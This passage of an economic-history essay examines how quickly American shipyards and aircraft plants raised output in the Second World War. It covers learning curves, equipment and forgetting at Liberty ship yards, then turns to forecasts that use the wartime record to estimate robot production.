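The United States Maritime Commission, the federal agency responsible for the merchant fleet, started its emergency program with nine yards, according to the naval history blog post *Liberty Ships Part 2* (Naval Gazing, 2021). *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) uses the Commission's archives to trace the waves of orders that followed. The government announced 200 ships in January 1941, and Congress paid for another 200 in March. Pearl Harbor and heavy losses to submarines in the spring of 1942 led to more contracts. Sixteen yards delivered 2,580 standard cargo ships, plus 119 tankers, coal carriers and military transports that also counted as Liberties. From December 1942 onward, the Allies built ships faster than they lost them, according to Naval Gazing (2021).

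Like Willow Run, the yards had to hire beginners. Employment in all American shipyards, including naval and repair yards, rose from 168,000 in June 1940 to 1,723,000 in December 1943, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards* (May 1945). Even if everyone from 1940 had stayed, nine out of ten workers at the peak would have been new. On the Pacific coast, where several of the biggest Liberty yards stood, employment grew 32-fold in three and a half years.

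### Building a ship in pieces

Shipbuilders had traditionally built a hull plate by plate on the shipway, joining the plates with rivets. The Liberty yards did much of the work away from the shipway. Steel came in on the inland side of the yard and passed through a large prefabrication area, where workers built major sections of the ship. Rails or cranes carried the sections to the shipway, and tall revolving cranes lifted them into place. Naval Gazing describes 200-ton deckhouses that four cranes lifted aboard in one piece.

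Welders joined the pieces of one Liberty along almost 600,000 feet of joints, or about 114 miles, according to Thompson. Welding took up about a third of the direct labor (work on the ship itself). In the prefabrication area, workers could turn a plate so that the joint faced up, which made hand welding easier and let the yards use automatic machines. On the shipway, a welder had to follow the joint wherever it ran.

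Once the main structure was complete, the yard launched the hull and moved it to a nearby dock for painting, wiring and rigging. Workers usually laid another keel on the empty shipway within a day. The number of shipways, and how long each hull occupied one, therefore set the yard's output:

ships launched per month = shipways × 30 ÷ days each hull spends on the shipway

A yard with 12 shipways that keeps each hull on a shipway for 120 days launches three ships a month. If prefabrication cuts the stay to 24 days, the yard launches 15 a month. This increase doesn't require less labor per ship, although in practice labor fell too.

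### Days and hours

Thompson collected the figures below for the four yards that built the most Liberties. Days run from keel laying to delivery. The record columns give each yard's lowest labor and shortest time.

| Yard | Labor hours, first ship | Labor hours, record | Labor hours, last ship | Days, first ship | Days, record | Days, last ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calship, Los Angeles | 1,735,000 | 406,000 | 475,000 | 273 | 31 | 48 |
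| Richmond No. 2, California | 1,164,000 | 302,000 | 352,000 | 159 | 25 | 27 |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield, Baltimore | 1,199,000 | 412,000 | 465,000 | 244 | 28 | 40 |
| Oregon, Portland | 1,058,000 | 294,000 | 530,000 | 253 | 20 | 25 |

Calship's last Liberty ship took as much labor as 33 B-24s at the rate San Diego had reached in January 1944. Between Calship's first Liberty and its last, labor hours fell 73 percent, but the price fell only 29 percent, from $3.8 million to $2.7 million. A good part of the price must have gone to steel, engines and other supplies, which the yard's own workers could not make cheaper.

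Days per ship are a less reliable measure than labor hours. The count of days starts when workers lay the keel, so it leaves out the time spent on sections they finished beforehand. The more a yard prefabricated, the more work the count left out.

The *Robert E. Peary* was the extreme case, so the table leaves it out. Richmond No. 2 launched it in November 1942, about four and a half days after laying the keel, and delivered it within seven. The yard had built much of the ship in large sections in advance. Thompson calls it a publicity stunt, and the yard's next fastest ship took 25 days. The *Peary* showed that a yard could assemble a hull in days if it had the sections ready and put its cranes and workers on one ship. But at that pace, the yard's 12 shipways would have launched 80 ships a month, and it built only 351 Liberties in the whole program.

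### Starting in a half-finished yard

The California Shipbuilding Corporation, or Calship, has the best records. Construction of the yard began on 10 January 1941, the day the Commission approved the money. Workers laid the first keel on 24 May and delivered the ship on 27 February 1942. Calship took about 13 and a half months to deliver its first ship, somewhat less than Willow Run, which took nearly 17 months from groundbreaking to its first unit, or nearly 19 from the letters of intent. Howard Vickery, the Commission's vice-chairman, told Congress in August 1942 that a yard took about a year to build and "get really producing".

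Calship delivered the *Finley Peter Dunne* on 30 June 1943, 16 months after its first Liberty ship. The *Dunne* took less labor and fewer days to build than any other Liberty from the yard. Over the whole run, from February 1942 to May 1944, Calship delivered about 13 Liberties a month.

The shipyards started production sooner than Ford partly because they could build ships before the yards were finished. Calship laid its first keel four and a half months after construction of its yard began. Workers at South Portland, Maine, laid their first keel in September 1941. In January 1942 only five of the yard's seven planned cranes had arrived and only three worked, but four ships were under way, two of them welded mostly by hand. A manager there reported that much of the prefabrication area was unfinished or had no crane.

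Building this way used a lot of labor because workers had to do on the shipway, with the wrong equipment, what they would later do on the ground. Labor per ship at Calship varied erratically from one keel to the next until the 21st, laid on 29 January 1942, and then fell fairly steadily. The 20th ship, begun two weeks earlier, took 157 days, and the 21st took 119. Thompson infers that some of the early shipways had only limited access to the prefabrication buildings.

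### The case for learning

Allan Searle of the Bureau of Labor Statistics first brought the shipyards' gains to economists' attention in a December 1945 article, which the bureau reprinted as *Productivity changes in selected wartime shipbuilding programs* (Searle 1946). Searle found that labor per ship fell by 12 to 24 percent each time the total number of ships a yard had built doubled. That range fits the learning-curve formula that Wright had derived from aircraft production before the war.

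Leonard Rapping's study of 1965 gave the learning explanation its standard form. Rapping wanted to know whether experience still mattered after allowing for the size of a yard and its workforce, so the equation included all of them:

y = A × e^(λt) × W^α × L^β × Y^γ

Here y is a yard's deliveries in a month, measured in tons, W is its number of shipways, L is the hours its employees worked that month, and Y is the total it had delivered before then. The term with t would pick up any general improvement over time that had nothing to do with a yard's own output. A is a constant, and the exponents measure how strongly each factor affects deliveries.

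Using data from 15 yards, Rapping found that γ averaged 0.23, which means a yard with twice the experience delivered about 17 percent more ships from the same shipways and hours. The gain ranged from 11 to 34 percent across versions of the equation. Once the equation included experience, the passage of time had no significant effect, which seemed to rule out that all the yards were simply improving together over time.

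The Liberty program looks like an unusually tidy economic case because many yards built the same ship, started at different times and reported to one agency. The economist Robert Lucas, in a 1993 article that Thompson quotes, called the Liberty data "the best evidence I know of" on how productivity changes on the job, and praised "the cleanness of the experiment". Rapping had earlier urged extreme caution in using the estimates.

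Rapping's exponents for shipways and labor added up to about 1.75, so a yard that doubled both would have delivered more than three times as many ships. Some economies of scale are plausible, but economies this large suggest that the equation left out something important.

The shipyards were also unusual in the war economy. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* finds that output per combined unit of labor and capital in US manufacturing fell 3.7 percent a year between 1941 and 1944.

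### Counting the cranes

Rapping measured each yard's capital by its number of shipways because no better figures were available. That number hardly changed once a yard was open, so the equation treated a yard's equipment as nearly constant. Thompson found out what the yards had actually bought. Every yard had to report its spending on each ship to the Commission every fifteen days, and the Commission kept its own auditors on site. The auditors' worksheets, in the National Archives, give the labor for each Calship vessel. Other files record when the Commission authorized money for new equipment.

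Calship's equipment grew while the yard was building ships. The first two authorizations, $9.1 million for 14 shipways and the facilities around them, were only about a third of what the yard eventually received. In January 1942, when Calship had already laid about 20 keels, the Commission approved $2.8 million for more prefabrication buildings and automatic welding. In June it added $1.9 million for more welding equipment and for bigger cranes, which could lift bigger sections. Smaller sums added up to another $8.2 million. The last $4.7 million, in April 1943, was mainly for converting the yard to a different ship. Calship had 16 shipways at its peak, only two more than the first authorizations paid for, so counting shipways would miss most of the later spending. Across existing yards, the Commission spent $31 million on extra facilities in the year to June 1944 without adding a shipway.

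The more productive yards generally had more equipment and space. Four yards with above-average productivity had 41 tons of crane capacity per shipway, compared with 27 tons at three below-average yards, and 60 percent more prefabrication space. But Bethlehem-Fairfield was among the less productive yards even though it had spent more on machinery per shipway than any of the other six.

Calship's capital and experience grew almost in step, with a correlation of 0.91. When Thompson fitted Rapping's equation to Calship, the exponent on past output was 0.30, and with capital in place of past output it was 0.34. A researcher who had only the ship count would therefore have attributed to experience any gains that came from capital, such as cranes.

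The extra spending may itself reflect learning, because managers may have known which cranes to buy from having built ships. Vickery told Congress that the spending came from people thinking of new things they wanted, "like the youngster with candy who wants more". But Thompson points out that the January 1942 money came on the same day as a contract for 109 more ships, and the June money on the same day as a contract for 60. Officials justified both by the need to meet the larger orders. This explains when the money came, but not whether managers who had never built a ship would have spent it as well.

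In the 1997 paper, Thompson also divided the whole fall in labor per ship at Calship among its causes, and attributed the 45 percent fall over the first 20 ships entirely to the unfinished state of the yard. For later ships, the estimates implied that 1 percent more capital cut labor per ship by about 1.6 percent. Together with changes in employment, shifts and quality, these effects explained almost all of the fall, and Thompson concluded that the exercise "left no room for learning by doing".

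That conclusion is too strong. An effect of that size means that doubling the equipment would cut labor by two-thirds, which is hard to believe of equipment alone. The method also biases the result. Because the capital figures were rough, Thompson replaced them with values predicted from the date and the number of ships already built. The number of ships built is the usual measure of experience, and it appeared nowhere else in the equation, so the estimated effect of capital would have included whatever practice contributed.

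Attributing all the labor savings over the first 20 ships to the completion of the yard is also an assumption. Calship's labor per ship fell by about 13 percent with each doubling of cumulative output between the first ship and the 21st, and by about 16 percent per doubling from the 21st to the 336th. The rate was similar while the half-built yard was still receiving cranes and after it was complete, so a smooth learning curve is poor evidence that learning produced it.

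The journal version, published four years later, makes a weaker claim. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 2001) reports that the estimated learning rate is sensitive to the new capital data, and that some of the yards' measured productivity gains came at the expense of quality. Learning still explains part of the gains, but how much depends on how a researcher counts the equipment.

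### One yard, two learning rates

Suppose a yard spends a million labor hours on its first ship and 262,000 on its 64th. Cumulative output doubled six times between the two, and labor per ship fell by 20 percent with each doubling. An estimate based only on labor hours and ship count would therefore give a learning rate of 20 percent.

Now suppose the yard owned $10 million of equipment at the start, $20 million by the eighth ship and $40 million by the 64th, and that each doubling of equipment cuts labor by 20 percent regardless of experience. The formula gains a term:

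labor for the nth ship = a × n^(−b) × (K ÷ K₁)^(−c)

K is the equipment in place when workers build that ship, K₁ is the equipment at the start, and c measures how much equipment saves.

| Ship | Equipment | Hours recorded | Hours with no new equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 8 | $20 million | 512,000 | 640,000 |
| 64 | $40 million | 262,000 | 410,000 |

If each doubling of equipment saved a fifth of the labor, practice alone would have brought the yard down to 410,000 hours, a learning rate of about 14 percent. If it saved a third, the learning rate would be only about 8 percent. If it saved two-thirds, as Thompson estimated in 1997, equipment would explain more than the whole improvement, and practice would seem to have made the workers slower.

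All these accounts fit the recorded hours equally well, because equipment and the ship count rose together. To choose between them, a researcher needs a yard that got its cranes early or late relative to its output. The choice matters for planning new yards. If the learning rate is 14 percent, a yard that opened with all $40 million of equipment would spend 640,000 hours on its first ship. It would start with more than the equipment gains the other yard made over its first three doublings of the ship count. But it would still have to build 64 ships to get down to 262,000 hours, however much money it spent.

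### Speed and cracked hulls

On 16 January 1943 the day-old tanker *Schenectady* broke in two in calm water beside the dock at Swan Island, Oregon. According to the Coast Guard's report, people heard the crack at least a mile away, and only the bottom plating held. Ten other ships, eight of them standard Liberties, had already cracked dangerously, but the *Schenectady* broke in full view of Portland, and newspapers reported it the next day.

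Inspectors sorted fractures into two classes. A class I fracture destroyed the ship or put it in immediate danger, and a class II fracture could grow into a class I. By June 1946, 103 Liberties had suffered at least one class I fracture and another 291 a class II, together about 15 percent of the fleet. The rate was higher at Calship, where 63 of the yard's 306 standard ships had fractures.

Engineers disagreed about why the hulls cracked. Some blamed stresses that welding had locked into the hull, which rough seas or a sudden drop in temperature could release. Welded hulls also lacked riveted seams, which could stop a crack. When the ore ship *Belle Isle* split across its deck in February 1943, the riveted seams on its sides kept the crack from spreading further. Other investigators blamed bad welding. Automatic welding machines, which spread through the yards in late 1942, had weakened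 some critical joints. Bonuses for fast work also encouraged fraud. Some Baltimore welders laid unfused electrodes and bits of iron in the groove between two plates and covered them with a thin weld, which left the joint weak.

The authorities had accepted some of this risk. In early 1942, the American Bureau of Shipping, which coordinated safety inspections, wrote to inspectors and yards that finishing serviceable ships early mattered more to the country than the perfection needed for full durability.

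Thompson tested whether ships built faster were weaker, using Calship's labor records and the Coast Guard's list of fractures. The 1997 paper estimates the chance that a ship would crack from its direct labor hours and length of service, allowing for design changes that the Commission imposed on all yards in the spring of 1943. Before those changes, the predicted chance rose from almost nothing for a ship with 1.25 million hours of direct labor to nearly a third for one with 350,000. After them, a ship with 350,000 hours had about a one in ten chance. The link between low labor and cracking held when Thompson also allowed for the date the keel was laid, so it was not just a result of later ships being both quicker to build and worse. But it is a correlation within one yard, and automatic welding could have both saved labor and weakened joints.

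Thompson assumes that a class I fracture takes away two months of a ship's service and requires 150,000 hours of repairs, while a class II fracture takes away one month and requires 50,000 hours. For a ship that took 500,000 hours to build and served two and a half years, the average fracture at Calship was therefore equivalent to losing roughly 100,000 hours of labor. At a one-in-three risk, the expected loss was about 34,000 hours per ship. By then, the yard was using over a million fewer hours per ship than on its first. Measured in labor alone, the gain from building faster was many times the loss from fractures, but this estimate leaves out the sailors on ships that broke up at sea.

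### Did the yards forget?

If a yard learns by building, it may also lose what it has learned as people leave and routines lapse. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, used the wartime shipyards to measure this and found that knowledge from production wore away quickly. Counting every ship a yard had ever built therefore overstated what it still knew. The usual way to model the loss is to let experience shrink a little each month:

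experience this month = (1 − d) × experience last month + ships built this month

Argote and colleagues estimate that d, the share of experience lost each month, is 15 to 25 percent, according to *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post on the research. At 15 percent, a yard that stopped building for a year would keep 14 percent of its experience, and at 25 percent it would keep 3 percent.

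Such high rates of forgetting would limit even a yard that never stopped building. If Calship, which averaged 13 ships a month, lost 20 percent of its experience each month, its useful experience would level off at the equivalent of 65 ships, because it would then lose as much each month as it gained. It would have come close to that limit within a year. With a monthly loss of 4 percent, the limit would be 325 ships, about as many Liberties as the yard ever built.

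Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the archives and found rates of forgetting much lower than earlier estimates, which "may well be zero". The blog post quotes a range of 3 to 6 percent a month for Thompson's work, which would leave a yard with between about half and 70 percent of its experience after a year's pause. The new data accounted for the mix of ships each yard was building, because a change in the mix can easily look like forgetting. When Calship built 30 tankers in the middle of 1943, its labor per ship became erratic. A researcher who did not know about the tankers would see hours rise while experience grew, and would naturally attribute the rise to forgetting.

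The causes are also hard to separate at the end of the program. All four of the largest yards used more labor on their last Liberty than on the one that took the least labor. The increase was 13 to 17 percent at three yards and 80 percent at Oregon. Forgetting could explain the rise, but so could the switch to another type of ship, for which the Bureau of Labor Statistics says yards sometimes laid off workers and rebuilt shipways. The rise in Boeing's hours in 1944 is hard to interpret for the same reason.

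Thompson's lower estimates of forgetting are more convincing for the shipyards because they rest on better information about what each yard was making. They don't show that factories in general retain what they learn. The Liberty yards seldom stopped, so their records contain few long gaps in production, when forgetting would be easiest to see. In aircraft manufacturing, *Learning and Forgetting* finds strong evidence of forgetting, and that only part of a company's experience carries over from one generation of an aircraft to the next.

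### Why ships were easier than bombers

A cargo ship can be out of date and still be useful. The Maritime Commission never much liked the Liberty, which it thought too slow, according to Naval Gazing's *Victory Ships* (2022). By late 1942 it was planning a faster ship, the Victory, with a target speed of 15 knots, but the yards kept building Liberties in the meantime. Freezing the B-24's design in 1942 would have given Ford a smoother line, but the Army would have received more training aircraft like Ford's first 490.

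The Commission also kept small changes away from the shipways. Naval Gazing reports that yards often finished a ship and sent it straight to a repair yard to have doors or similar fittings replaced. The Army's modification centers also altered finished bombers, but they had far more to change.

The yards coped when the Commission ordered changes to the hull between February and April 1943 because of the cracks. Calship set its labor record on a ship it began after those changes. The yards' main tools were cranes, welding machines and large floors, which, unlike Ford's dies, could be used to build any steel hull. But a bigger change hurt the yards. Converting Calship to build the heavier Victory ship cost $4.7 million, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics warned that a major interruption would wipe out the savings from repeating one ship.

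Shipyard layout also helped. Each hull had its own shipway, so a missing part held up one ship instead of a whole line. A yard with three working cranes could build ships slowly by hand, while Ford had to wait for its tools.

The fixed design explains less about the wait for the first ship than about what followed. Measured from groundbreaking, Calship's first delivery came only three or four months sooner than Ford's first bomber, and much of that lead came from starting ships in an unfinished yard. Within 16 months of its first delivery, Calship had cut its labor per ship by three-quarters. Apart from those that cracked, the ships it delivered in the first of those months were as useful to the Allies as the ships it delivered in the last.

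## Why could American war output grow so quickly overall?

Willow Run took 38 months to come close to a bomber an hour, and Calship took more than a year to deliver its first ship. Yet the American aircraft industry as a whole more than doubled its output each year on average between 1940 and 1944. The table gives the number of military aircraft the government accepted and their airframe weight, including spare parts, both from *The Production Record*. The last two columns are calculated from the weights.

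| Year | Military aircraft | Airframe weight (million pounds) | Weight compared with the year before | Doubling time at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,086 | 24.6 | | |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 90.5 | 3.7 times | 6 months |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 314.8 | 3.5 times | 7 months |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 758.8 | 2.4 times | 9 months |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 1,101.1 | 1.5 times | 22 months |

The number of aircraft grew about 16-fold in four years, doubling every 12 months. Airframe weight grew 45-fold, doubling roughly every nine months, because the aircraft also got bigger. Trainers fell from 48 percent of the aircraft accepted in 1941 to 8 percent in 1944, while bombers rose from 21 to 36 percent.

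Output grew fastest at the start, when it was still small. In 1940 Germany built 10,826 aircraft and Britain 15,049, both well ahead of the United States. In 1944 Willow Run alone produced 92.6 million pounds of airframe, about as much as the whole country had in 1941. By then demand was no longer rising. National output peaked at 9,113 aircraft in March 1944 and fell as the armed services cut their orders.

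### More workers or better methods?

The official historians estimate that the industry's workforce, including subcontractors, grew perhaps sixteenfold over these years and its floor space perhaps twelvefold. Output per worker rose about 2.6 times, from 1.05 pounds of airframe per working day in July 1941 to 2.70 in July 1944. Together, the growth in the workforce and in output per worker implies about a 41-fold increase in production, close to the 45-fold rise in weight.

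Because these factors multiply, they are easiest to compare by counting doublings. A 45-fold increase is about 5.5 doublings. The number of workers grew sixteenfold, which is four doublings, and higher output per worker added about 1.4. More workers therefore account for nearly three-quarters of the growth. Floor space per worker fell by about a quarter, which plants managed partly by running extra shifts.

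This is hard to reconcile with the historians' own conclusion that new production techniques mattered more than any other factor. Another of their figures, accepted airframe weight per employee, supports that conclusion better. It rose from 21 pounds a month in January 1941 to 96 in May 1944, or 4.6 times. But it seems to cover only the main contractors' employees, whose numbers rose about tenfold, since ten times 4.6 is again close to the 45-fold growth. If so, it counts parts made by subcontractors as those employees' output. Even on this measure, added workers account for about three-fifths of the growth.

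This arithmetic leaves out the historians' better argument, that dividing the work into simple steps let factories hire people who had never built an aircraft. The country probably could not have trained enough all-round mechanics in time. These methods were new mainly to aircraft, however. The economic historian Field (2018), in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, argues that wartime producers applied techniques that American companies had learned between the wars by making cars and refrigerators.

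### What was in place before the war

Some of the preparation began before 1940. In 1938 Britain ordered up to 250 Hudson bombers from Lockheed, a contract worth several times the company's annual revenue. By 1940 Britain and France together had ordered more than 6,000 American planes and invested $72 million in American aircraft factories. Employment in the industry tripled between 1938 and 1940, so it was already expanding when Roosevelt asked for 50,000 aircraft. Foreign money probably brought the expansion forward by about a year.

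Designers had also started work by June 1940 on ten of the twelve major combat aircraft listed in *The Production Record*. The five begun after 1938 took about three years on average to go from the start of design to the 500th aircraft. At that pace, a bomber begun in December 1941, the month of Pearl Harbor, would have reached its 500th unit in December 1944. The rapid growth of 1942 and 1943 came from making aircraft that engineers had largely finished designing.

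American war output could grow quickly partly because millions of people were out of work. Unemployment was close to 15 percent in 1940, and Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, counts five million Americans still unemployed at the end of 1941. Gropman denies that the output was a miracle, because the United States also had abundant raw materials, good transport and two oceans that kept enemy bombers away. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, tested how much the idle workers mattered. They found that from January 1942 until output peaked, munitions production grew faster in months that followed higher unemployment. But unemployment and growth were both falling over that period, so other things that slowed production may explain part of the result.

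Private companies would not have built enough factories on their own. A bomber plant might be worthless when the war ended, and banks were reluctant to lend for one. The government therefore paid for most of the new aircraft plants, often through an agency called the Defense Plant Corporation, and companies ran them. In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, Field (2025) estimates that government-owned plant and equipment added 8 percent to private manufacturing capital in 1941 and 50 percent in 1944. Government support also made companies more willing to expand. Critics had faulted the aluminum producer Alcoa for expanding too slowly, but once the government offered contracts with good profits and little risk, it built new plants and tripled its production between 1941 and 1943.

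Buyers cared little about price. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) reports that the rules for placing contracts in 1940 listed 12 criteria, including speed, quality and price. By March 1942 there were three, with speed of delivery first and price no longer included. Corporate profits after tax rose about 40 percent between 1939 and 1942.

The government also stopped most competing production. In 1939 the car industry used 18 percent of the country's steel and 80 percent of its rubber. Its leaders resisted cuts in 1941, arguing that only a small part of their plant could make munitions. Modest cuts began that August, and car production ended in February 1942. This freed materials and also subcontractors, which aircraft makers had struggled to find because of car orders. The car industry, including Buick, Studebaker and Ford, went on to build about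 56 percent of the 802,000 military aircraft engines. Conversion preserved people and experience more than equipment. The car companies scrapped many specialized tools and dies, and Ford's existing tools met only about a tenth of its needs for making aircraft engines.

### The bottleneck moved

Even with these advantages, only about one in 12 of the aircraft that the United States built between 1940 and 1945 was finished by Pearl Harbor, according to Field. The first shortage was of factories and machine tools. Martin's bomber plant at Omaha was due to be fully equipped by 1 January 1942, but on that date it had only half its machine tools. A shortage at one small supplier could also hold up a large plant, because an engine or airframe could not leave the factory without every part.

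The machine-tool industry was small and specialized, but it grew quickly. Field puts its output at roughly 7,000 tools a year during the Depression, 110,000 in 1940 and 185,000 in 1941. Output reached an annual rate of 365,000 in August 1942. By the end of that year aircraft plants had most of the tools they needed, and by 1944 machine-tool production had fallen to less than half its peak.

Aluminum then became the main worry. In 1940 the Air Corps had relied on estimates from Alcoa, then the only American producer, and these proved much too low. American capacity rose from 325 million pounds a year in 1939 to 2.3 billion in 1943, but aircraft makers also needed the metal in particular forms, such as forgings, high-strength sheet and extrusions, which are long sections made by forcing metal through a shaped opening. Some companies hoarded these forms while others ran short. In March 1942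 Robert Lovett, the War Department's civilian head of aviation, wrote that Ford could double its daily output of large aircraft engines if it could get the aluminum.

Officials disagreed about how serious the materials shortage really was. In March 1943 Charles Wilson, who chaired the government's Aircraft Production Board, blamed a lag in output on poor management, while the Army Air Forces blamed materials. Wilson had a point about hoarding and badly timed orders, and the Air Forces tended to side with the manufacturers. After the summer of 1943 aluminum shortages delayed production only in isolated cases, and by the end of the year the government had canceled three new extrusion plants.

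Labor was the last of the three concerns, and the least serious. Manufacturers could hire beginners, and many new plants were in the interior, where there was less competition for workers. In June 1942 only 6 percent of the main contractors' employees worked away from the two coasts, but two years later almost half did. Skilled workers and supervisors were harder to find. The five biggest airframe makers averaged about 3,500 employees each in late 1938 and more than 100,000 by the end of 1943. According to a study quoted by the official historians, the time companies needed to build larger management teams was one of the main limits on the speed of expansion. Unlike the shortages of tools and metal, this shortage lasted through most of the war.

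Manufacturers sometimes neglected spare parts to keep up their delivery figures for complete aircraft. This caused a shortage, and by the summer of 1941 the Air Corps was using about a fifth of its new planes for parts. As late as August 1943 the Army Air Forces ordered cuts of up to 200 planes in B-24 production so that factories could make spares. The cuts may have reduced Willow Run's output of complete bombers that summer, though Ford was already behind schedule.

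### Did central planning speed up production?

Many historians credit the government's Controlled Materials Plan with turning a slow start into a success. Under the earlier system, officials rated each contract by its importance, but they gave so many contracts the top rating that the ratings were of little use. The new plan rationed steel, copper and aluminum. The War Production Board divided the metals among a few large claimants, such as the Army, the Navy and the Maritime Commission, which divided their shares among their contractors. The Board announced the plan in November 1942, began a trial in April 1943 and made it compulsory that July.

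Landon-Lane and Rockoff's statistical tests show no general acceleration in munitions output when the plan took effect, although the 78 percent rise between 1942 and 1943 seems to support the plan's reputation. Growth sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944. Their monthly figures show that output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak by July 1943. Contractors also received only 93 percent of the carbon steel that the Board had allotted to their agencies in the third quarter of 1943. If steel had still been desperately scarce, they would have claimed nearly all of it.

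The plan could still have helped aircraft makers, whose output per hour kept rising for several quarters after July 1943. The official historians credit it with a smoother flow of metal. But the office that allocated aluminum to aircraft plants overstated its needs for the first two quarters, so the plan did not properly constrain aircraft production until about two months before output peaked.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest that the early delay was simply the time it took to build factories, equip them and train people. They compare the mobilization to a gold rush, with companies and workers hurrying to supply a government that would buy almost anything at a profitable price. They do not measure construction times, but the dates are consistent with their interpretation. Knudsen reportedly forecast that reaching peak output would take three years. Counted from the middle of 1940, that would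 be the middle of 1943, when munitions output was close to its peak.

The government still played a large part in this gold rush. It created the demand, paid for the plants and shut down car production. Part of the delay was also avoidable. The government could do little to shorten the wait for a factory once it had placed an order, but it could have ordered earlier. Gropman argues that the United States could have produced more weapons sooner, and notes that setting up all the agencies that directed the effort took from August 1939 to May 1943. The five million people unemployed at the end of 1941 are good evidence for this view.

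### Experience and the passage of time

Costs fell as output grew, but it is usually hard to tell whether producers learned by making more units or methods simply improved over time, because most industries grow steadily. Low prices also attract buyers, so low costs can be a cause of higher output as well as a result of it. Wartime production is a better test because battlefield needs drove demand and output often rose and then fell. Production of Ford's M-20 armored car, for example, reached 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the next spring, yet the labor needed for each car kept falling.

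Lafond and colleagues added time to the usual learning curve:

cost of the nth unit = a × n^(−b) × e^(−mt)

Here t is the number of months elapsed, and m is the monthly rate at which cost falls regardless of how many units a plant makes. The study used three sets of data: monthly labor hours for 152 aircraft, ship and vehicle series, early and late unit costs for 523 kinds of munitions, and price indexes for branches of the War Department. The learning rates below are calculated from its estimates of b.

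| Data | Learning rate | Share of the fall in cost due to time |
|---|---|---|
| Labor hours | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of munitions | 4% | 60% |
| War Department contract prices | 7% | 54% |

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in the *Journal of Economic History*, conclude that experience and time contributed about equally to the fall in costs across the three datasets. If they are right, placing larger orders sooner speeds up only part of that fall. The rest, which might come from better machine tools and methods borrowed from other plants, happens over time regardless of the size of the orders.

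The even split is an average over very different products, and some of the estimates are fragile. When the study let each branch of the War Department have its own time trend, the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared. The results also depend on guesses about producers' earlier experience, such as the assumption that it equaled 20 percent of wartime production for every aircraft model. The measured effect of experience also includes the effects of anything else that grew along with output, such as the cranes that complicated the Liberty ship figures. The government tended to give orders to plants that were already productive, so demand depended partly on cost.

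### Why manufacturing as a whole became less efficient

*The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, also by Field, reports that even as labor hours per bomber fell, American manufacturing as a whole became less efficient. Its output per combined unit of labor and capital fell 5.1 percent a year between 1941 and 1945, or almost a fifth in total. It partly recovered after the war but still fell by an average of 1.4 percent a year from 1941 to 1948. Between 1929 and 1941 it had grown by about 3 percent a year.

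Both trends are possible because factories changed what they made. Suppose a factory produces refrigerators worth $100 for each hour of labor. It switches to bombers and produces only $40 worth an hour at first, then $80. Its workers have become twice as productive at making bombers, but the factory still produces a fifth less per hour than it did when it made refrigerators. If the Army then asks for a different bomber, output per hour falls again.

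Field argues that most wartime learning was useful only for particular products, which companies soon stopped making. Transport equipment other than cars, mainly aircraft and ships, rose from 2.2 percent of manufacturing output in 1941 to 20.7 percent in 1944, then fell to 2.7 percent in 1948. Many of the machine tools and jigs were scrapped. The 2018 paper estimated that manufacturing productivity fell 0.55 percent a year from 1941 to 1948. Counting government-owned plants as manufacturing capital raises the estimated decline to 1.4 percent a year, so part of the decline reflects factories that were of little use in peacetime.

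The economist Robert Gordon disagrees. He argued in a 2016 book that the war raised American productivity permanently because people do not forget better methods. Gordon estimated that productivity in the whole economy grew about 3.4 percent a year between 1940 and 1950. Field replies that this figure includes the recovery from the Depression, because unemployment was still high in 1940, and that growth from 1941 to 1948 could not have exceeded 2.63 percent. Most of that growth came from sectors such as trade, railroads and utilities, which the war had deprived of new equipment.

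The figures for the war years are less certain, because the government was the only buyer of bombers and no market set their prices. A B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24. The higher price reflected a better aircraft if a B-29 was worth three B-24s to the Army, but if it was worth less, part of the increase was inflation and productivity was lower than it appeared. Comparing 1941 with 1948 largely avoids this problem, since in both years factories mostly made goods that ordinary customers bought.

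## Do forecasts of robot production read the wartime record correctly?

American aircraft output more than doubled each year on average during the war, while Ford needed about three years to get one new plant producing a bomber an hour. Forecasters of robot production have used both facts. Some cite the war to show that car factories can switch products. Others use it to estimate how long a new factory takes, or how fast a whole industry can grow. Many start from what human engineers and workers achieved in the 1940s, then add a speed-up from advanced AI.

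### A billion robots from car factories

In January 2025 Todd asked how quickly robots could join the workforce once they could do most physical jobs. Companies were then making perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots a year, at about $100,000 each. Todd expects the price to fall to $10,000 if output rises a thousandfold. If a robot at that price worked around the clock for three years, its hardware would cost about 40 cents an hour. Billions of people do physical work, so Todd thinks demand could reach a billion robots a year.

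To estimate whether factories could make that many, Todd compares the weight of the machines:

robots per year = cars per year × weight of a car × conversion efficiency ÷ weight of a robot

The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which weigh 135 billion kilograms in total at 1,500 kilograms each. If car factories used half of that capacity to make 80-kilogram robots, they would produce about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion. Todd suggests the conversion might take under five years, and cites the car companies' wartime switch to planes and tanks as the precedent.

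Carl Shulman, an independent researcher whose ideas have influenced many AI forecasters, made a similar argument in June 2023. He told the podcaster Patel, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, that American industry converted to military production "over several years", and that the car industry could make a billion human-sized robots a year if it produced the same mass of machines as today. Shulman counts just over 60 million cars a year, so at Todd's weights almost all of the mass that now goes into cars would have to go into robots.

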